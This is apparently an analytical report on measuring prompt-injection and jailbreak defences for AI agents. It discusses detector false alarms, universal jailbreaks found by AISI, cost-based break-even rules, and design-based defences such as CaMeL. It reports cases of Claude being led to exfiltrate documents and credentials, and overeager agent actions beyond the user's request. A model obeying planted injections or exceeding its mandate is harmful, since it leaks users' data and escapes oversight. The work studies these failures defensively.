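DRIFT was much better than PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini but worse on Gemini. The two models were similarly vulnerable without a defence, with the better attack succeeding 50% to 60% of the time on each. A tester who used GPT-4o-mini to choose a defence for Gemini would therefore have chosen the wrong one, even though neither baseline was close to zero. The attacker adapted separately to each combination of model and defence, so some of the difference may come from chance in its search.

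### Official guidance and government tests

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers. They should state what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough. The evidence can come from attacks on the whole system or on individual components, and the institute recommends that third parties gather or assess it. Under this guidance, a test with a helpful-only model is evidence about a component.

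In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the institute supports testing components because evaluating all safeguards at once is often too difficult. The article introduces a worked example by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level. Clymer and colleagues start with the risk from a helpful-only assistant, which answers every request, and estimate how much the safeguards reduce it. They count the model's refusal training as a safeguard, so their comparison measures all of the protection together, whereas the baseline B already includes the model's training.

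The tester measures protection in time instead of attack success. Red-teamers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the tester records how many each person has obtained after a given number of hours. Account bans would interrupt this work, so the red-teamers keep their accounts and are told when they would have been banned. A second team estimates how long it takes to get a new account, and the tester adds that time for each ban. This is a sensible way to combine separate tests, because the bans are counted during the attacks on the other safeguards. If the attacks that fool the classifiers also avoid bans, less time is added to the total.

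Clymer and colleagues require the safeguards tested to be a conservative proxy for the deployed ones, meaning no stronger than them. Classifiers guarding a helpful-only model can meet this condition. If skilled attackers need 100 hours to get past the classifiers alone, they should need at least as long when the model also refuses. This reasoning fails if the helpful-only model is less capable than the deployed one, or if its answers are easier for the classifiers to recognise.

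Such a result supports the claim that if someone finds a way to make the deployed model comply, and the attack resembles those in the test, the classifier will probably stop it. That evidence could justify keeping the classifier even when the current baseline is zero, because new attacks may raise the baseline. But the result doesn't show how often attacks will succeed in deployment, which also depends on how often the model complies and whether it complies with the attacks that the classifier misses. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes early attempts to use safeguard tests to estimate the remaining risk. They consider how well controls work together as well as individually.

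Government testers have used weakened models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes tests of the biological safeguards in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. From May 2025, OpenAI gave UK AISI helpful-only models and prototypes of its safeguards, and switched off selected safeguards so testers could examine individual parts. The testers could also read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors. They submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, which led OpenAI to fix faults in the product and retrain some classifiers. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic also gave British and American government researchers access to its classifier system and to Claude at different stages of development.

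OpenAI published no success rates with individual safeguards on and off, so the exercise doesn't show how much each one adds. The conditions also differed from those of a real attack, because OpenAI had switched off account bans and given the testers access that it acknowledges real attackers would lack. According to the institute, by the end of the exercise, finding a universal attack on the full system took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. This evidence applies to the system as a whole, and it suggests that monitoring would catch many attackers before they finished.

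*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers report how easily attackers can bypass safeguards and how well models perform after a bypass. A test with a helpful-only model can help estimate how easy the bypass is, but performance afterwards has to be measured on the deployed model under the same attack, because disguising a request may make the model's answers worse. GovAI also recommends judging safeguards separately for each major way a company offers a model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

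## What else can be measured, and when is a defence worth its cost?

A tester can measure a filter's detection rate and false alarm rate without connecting it to a model, by running it on texts already labelled as injections or harmless. The detection rate is the share of injections the filter flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless texts it flags. Neither rate depends on whether a model would have followed the injections, so a resistant model can't push them close to zero.

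A filter's detection rate and false alarm rate should be reported together, since a filter that flags everything detects every attack. Most filters flag texts that score above a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both rates. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) evaluates detectors at low false alarm rates because blocking legitimate requests interrupts people's work and makes them trust the safeguard less.

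Even a 1% false alarm rate is high when attacks are rare. Suppose one in every 1,000 texts that an agent reads contains an injection, and a filter catches 82% of injections but also flags 1% of harmless texts. In 100,000 texts it would raise 82 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false.

### Detectors on agents' own data

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) measured both rates for fifteen detectors on the kind of text that agents read. Liu took the correct tool calls for tasks in two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, and ran them without a language model, which gave outputs known to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks, ran the same calls again and labelled every output that had changed as injected.

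PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs, including a message confirming a password change. A task usually needs several outputs, so if one false alarm stopped a task, PIGuard would stop 59.8% of tasks. Horizon-Labs, a 2026 detector trained on agent-style inputs, flagged none of the harmless outputs.

The false alarm rates were fairly consistent between the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, but the detection rates were not. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, a detector called Prismor caught 72.2% of the injections in AgentDojo and 15.2% in τ-bench. Another detector, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% in AgentDojo. PIGuard's published training data contains 1,116 BIPIA inputs.

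PIGuard's training data also included most of the τ-bench attack instructions, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. It caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those instructions and 55.8% of the outputs containing unfamiliar ones. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs that resemble its training inputs in form, and that training on the attack's wording helps little. A published detection rate may therefore not apply to an operator's own agent, though the operator can measure false alarms on that agent's data without any attacks. Liu used only fixed attacks and describes the detection rates as upper bounds.

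Adjusting the threshold may not fix a poor detector. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tried every threshold on three detectors and still found a conflict between catching attacks and letting through harmless text that resembles them, such as security documentation.

A detection rate also doesn't show what the model would do with the text. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), fifteen models judged whether web pages contained injections and, separately, carried out tasks on those pages. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model also flagged it in the detection test. Evidently, a model can recognise an attack when asked to look for one and still follow it during other work.

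This result is encouraging for using a second copy of a model as a filter. The 74% is the catch rate among attacks that the model follows, which is the figure needed to calculate a breach rate. However, it pools all fifteen models, and the more easily fooled ones probably account for most of the cases. False alarms were also common. Even Claude Opus 5.5, which had the lowest rate among the frontier models, rejected about 4% to 5% of harmless pages.

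### Where each attack stops

A tester can also record the stage at which each attack fails. Suppose an agent encounters 900 of 1,000 planted injections. A filter removes 810, the model ignores 89 of the remaining 90, and a check on the agent's actions blocks the last one. The attack success rate is zero, but the tester can see from the log that every layer stopped at least one attack.

These counts favour whichever layer comes first. If the model would have ignored 808 of the 810 injections that the filter removed, the filter stopped only two that the model would have followed. The tester can check this by running the filter without letting it block anything and comparing its verdicts with what the model does. This comparison doesn't show how an attacker would adapt to the filter, and it reveals little about the action check, which can catch only the harmful actions that the model proposes.

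### Hours and dollars to the first success

Attacker effort is the number of attempts, hours of expert work or amount of money an attacker needs for a first success. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compares two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's red-teamers needed 10 minutes and a public attack to get the first system to answer requests about biological misuse. They needed more than seven hours and a new universal jailbreak for the second. The two attacks performed similarly once found, so the final success rate showed no improvement even though the effort rose about fortyfold. AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

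Effort can rise in this way because it depends on how rare working attacks are, while a patient attacker's eventual success depends only on whether one exists. If each hour of searching has the same small chance h of finding an attack, the search takes 1/h hours on average and always succeeds eventually. A defence that cuts h by 95% makes the average search twenty times longer but leaves the eventual success rate at 100%.

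Under the same model, a single search gives a very imprecise estimate of the average search time. One seven-hour search is compatible with an average from about 2 to 280 hours, and a fortyfold difference between two single searches has a p-value of about 0.05. Davies (2025), the head of AISI's red team, calls time a "pretty rough metric" in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*.

AISI's two systems also differed in more than their safeguards. Davies comes closer to isolating the effect of protection because the comparison uses a single model, on which a jailbreak took about 5 hours for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributes the gap to developers' investment in protecting a narrow set of topics. That investment can include both separate classifiers and extra training, so the gap doesn't show how much either adds alone.

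Later tests found similar differences between systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, measures effort in money. FAR.AI broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each but did not break those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the test gives only a lower limit on the cost of breaking those two.

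Estimates of the effort an attack takes can become outdated quickly. A jailbreak that took seven hours to find may take minutes to copy once it is published. Software can also replace expert time, and in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Making attacks take more effort protects most against people who have cheaper alternatives. A fraudster who expects to make $200 won't spend $300 on an attack, but a government might spend far more.

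### What ordinary users lose

Defences also have costs, which testers can measure however resistant the model is. Ma and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the 57 user tasks in AutoDojo with no attacks present. The share it completed is its clean utility:

| Defence on Claude Haiku 4.5 | Tasks completed | Clean utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 of 57 | 70.2% |
| Spotlighting | 40 of 57 | 70.2% |
| PromptGuard | 39 of 57 | 68.4% |
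| Progent | 36 of 57 | 63.2% |
| ProtectAI | 29 of 57 | 50.9% |
| PIGuard | 27 of 57 | 47.4% |
| DRIFT | 26 of 57 | 45.6% |
| CaMeL | 23 of 57 | 40.4% |

The static baseline on this model was already 0.3%, so the defences at the bottom of the table greatly reduced its usefulness while adding almost no measurable protection. PIGuard and ProtectAI cut clean utility by a quarter to a half on all five models that Ma and colleagues tested.

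With the fixed attack present, Haiku completed 61.4% of user tasks with no defence and 36.5% with PIGuard. Over 389 cases, PIGuard prevented one successful attack, but Haiku completed about 97 fewer user tasks.

A defence's effect on task completion depends on the kind of task. With DRIFT, Haiku completed 12 of 16 banking tasks, up from 9 without it, but 8 of 21 workplace-chat tasks, down from 20. An operator would have to measure the loss on its own tasks, which is much easier than measuring a tiny fall in attack success.

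A task can look complete even though a defence has made the model leave something out. A translation missing one suspicious sentence, for instance, may still read well. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces SecFid, a benchmark designed to detect such omissions. Each of its 1,168 cases contains a planted question that includes information the task needs. If the task is to list the universities in a document, for example, the planted question might ask which state Stanford is in. A model that obeys the question answers "California", one that treats it as data adds Stanford to the list, and one that suppresses it leaves Stanford out.

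Hermon and colleagues tested the trained defence SecAlign and another published defence, DefensiveTokens, on Llama 3.1 8B. The model did not obey the planted question 99.3% of the time with SecAlign and 98.1% with DefensiveTokens, so the two would score almost equally on an ordinary security test. But of the questions the model had obeyed when undefended, it treated 54% as data and suppressed 37% with SecAlign, compared with 27% and 60% with DefensiveTokens.

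SecFid can also distinguish between models whose attack success rate is at or near zero. In 252 tool-use cases, none of the three models tested obeyed the planted text, but the share of cases in which they also avoided suppressing it was only 53.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 72.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 67.1% for GPT-5.4. Undefended models may therefore resist some attacks by discarding text that a user needs.

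More training can reduce this loss. Hermon and colleagues trained the SecAlign model further to treat planted text as data. On editing tasks held out of training, the share of cases without suppression rose from 46.5% to 83.2%, and security stayed above 99%. That result comes from one small model and fixed attacks.

### The break-even rule

A defence pays for itself if the losses it prevents exceed its cost:

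attacks faced × fall in success rate × loss per success > cost of the defence

The cost of a defence includes the ordinary tasks it spoils as well as the price of running it. Suppose a company faces 100,000 attacks a year and loses $500 each time one succeeds. Its filter costs $10,000 a year to run and wrongly blocks 2,000 tasks worth $5 each, for a total cost of $20,000.

| Fall in attack success | Successes prevented | Loss prevented | Net result |
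|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 200 | $100,000 | $80,000 gain |
| 0.002 points | 2 | $1,000 | $19,000 loss |

The filter breaks even if it lowers the attack success rate by 0.04 percentage points. If each successful attack cost $1 million instead of $500, even the smaller fall, from 0.004% to 0.002%, would prevent $2 million in losses. But the company could hardly measure that fall, because detecting it would take about 1.2 million independent attacks in each arm.

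Some defences mainly reduce the other two terms. Making an attack more expensive may reduce the number of attacks, and limiting what an agent can reach reduces the loss from each success. The loss per success is an average that one rare disaster can dominate, so a company that has seen only small incidents may greatly underestimate it.

In the AutoDojo results, Haiku completed 14 fewer of the 57 tasks with DRIFT, a loss of 24.6 points of clean utility. Without a defence, the fixed attack succeeded once in 389 cases. Under the rule, if every task came under attack, a perfect defence with the same utility loss would break even only if a successful attack did about 95 times as much damage as a failed task. If one task in 1,000 came under attack, the ratio would have to be about 95,000. The adaptive attack succeeded more often without a defence, which lowers that ratio to about 14,000. A ratio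 that high is conceivable for an agent that controls a company's payments but hardly for one that plans holidays.

Hermon and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a single suspicious passage. They recommend filtering it when the probability that it is unsafe exceeds

cost of dropping harmless text / (cost of dropping harmless text + cost of a successful attack)

If these costs are $5 and $1,000, the threshold is about 0.5% for a model that follows every attack. If the model follows only one attack in 500, letting an attack through costs $2 on average, and the threshold rises to about 71%. A filter tuned for a vulnerable model could therefore be far too cautious for one that already resists most attacks.

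### Keeping a layer whose benefit nobody can measure

New attacks are the best reason to keep such a layer. On Claude Opus 5, the defence value of Anthropic's probes in coding rose from less than half a point in July 2026 to 72.7 points against the stronger attacker used in September. The older fallback model may have contributed to that rise, but that is also a reason for caution, because the model that answers a request may not be the one the operator tested.

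An operator may also switch to another model later, perhaps a cheaper one. AISI notes that even a more capable model may be easier to attack if its defences haven't also improved.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues that defences should overlap because protection based on a model will never be completely effective. If layers fail independently, each one stops some of the attacks that get past the others. A layer can also help with problems that a prompt-injection test doesn't measure. Anthropic reports that auto mode catches roughly 83% of overeager actions, in which Claude goes beyond what the user asked for.

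The break-even rule can turn the argument about new attacks into a disagreement about a specific probability. Suppose the company above has a baseline near zero, but a new attack might raise it to 10% for one month before the developer fixes the model. The filter would stop half of the 833 successful attacks that month, saving about $208,000. At a cost of $20,000 a year, the filter is worth keeping if the chance of such a month is at least about 10% a year.

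But the lost utility is certain and continues every day. A layer can also give false assurance. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew, so a step meant to provide oversight could weaken it. An operator that trusts a useless filter may give its agent access to more data, which raises the loss when an attack succeeds.

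The layers may also miss the same attacks. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark of injection detectors for web agents, found that text detectors rely heavily on explicit instructions and miss attacks that lack them. Combining detectors produced a false alarm rate close to the sum of their individual rates, because they flagged different harmless texts. Another filter of the same kind can therefore add nearly all of its false alarms while catching fewer extra attacks than it would catch alone. Liu found a similar weakness with injections that ask for an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA's data, caught 93% of them, but no other detector caught more than 39%.

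These arguments favour keeping layers of defence that lose few tasks. Haiku completed one fewer task out of 57 with PromptGuard, so even a small chance of a new attack might justify using it, although it also added little protection on GPT-4o-mini. PIGuard lost 13 tasks and would need a much stronger case. An operator can also run a filter without letting it block anything, then switch blocking on when a new attack appears. This avoids the false alarms but lets the first attacks through.

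### Protection argued from design

The case for CaMeL rests mainly on what the agent is forbidden to do. If its policy forbids payments to account numbers found in emails, no wording of an email can produce such a payment. This holds even for attacks that nobody has written yet, which a record of failed attacks can't show. An operator can check the restriction by reading the policy and having a script propose the forbidden payment, so it doesn't matter how often the undefended model resists attacks.

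However, Ma and colleagues, who designed ROPE, say that it and CaMeL are immune to reworded injections only if the policy is correct. On GPT-5.4-mini, seven of 389 attacks succeeded with CaMeL installed, whether or not the attacker adapted. All seven were in travel tasks, where the fixed attack had succeeded only twice without a defence. This may be because the attacker's goal in those cases was to change the agent's answer, which a policy on tool calls may not cover. For example, a false hotel review can mislead a traveller without causing any forbidden action.

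The permitted actions have to be safe as well. Claude Cowork could contact only approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Claude upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on that service, even though the restriction worked as designed. Anthropic now thinks of approving an address as granting access to every function available there. It fixed the problem by rejecting requests that carry credentials other than the user's.

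The argument also fails if the attacker controls an input the design treats as trusted. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt that looked like routine work. Claude sent secret credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. CaMeL would have the same weakness in principle, because its program comes from the user's request. Anthropic says only limits on the agent's environment, such as blocked network connections and inaccessible files, work in this situation.

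A well-designed defence can still contain faulty code. Anthropic reports that standard isolation software held up well across its products, but a proxy it had written itself failed. Three flaws in Claude Code also let a project folder's contents take effect before the user agreed to trust the folder.

Finally, the user's request has to be detailed enough to plan from. If someone asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, the designer can't tell from the request alone which actions to allow. The designer must either block some legitimate work or let the list determine the actions, even though an attacker may have written part of it. CaMeL also needs someone to write policies for each kind of work. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier test of CaMeL on AgentDyn, whose tasks are more open-ended than AgentDojo's. The attack success rate was zero on every model, but none of the agents completed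 any user tasks.
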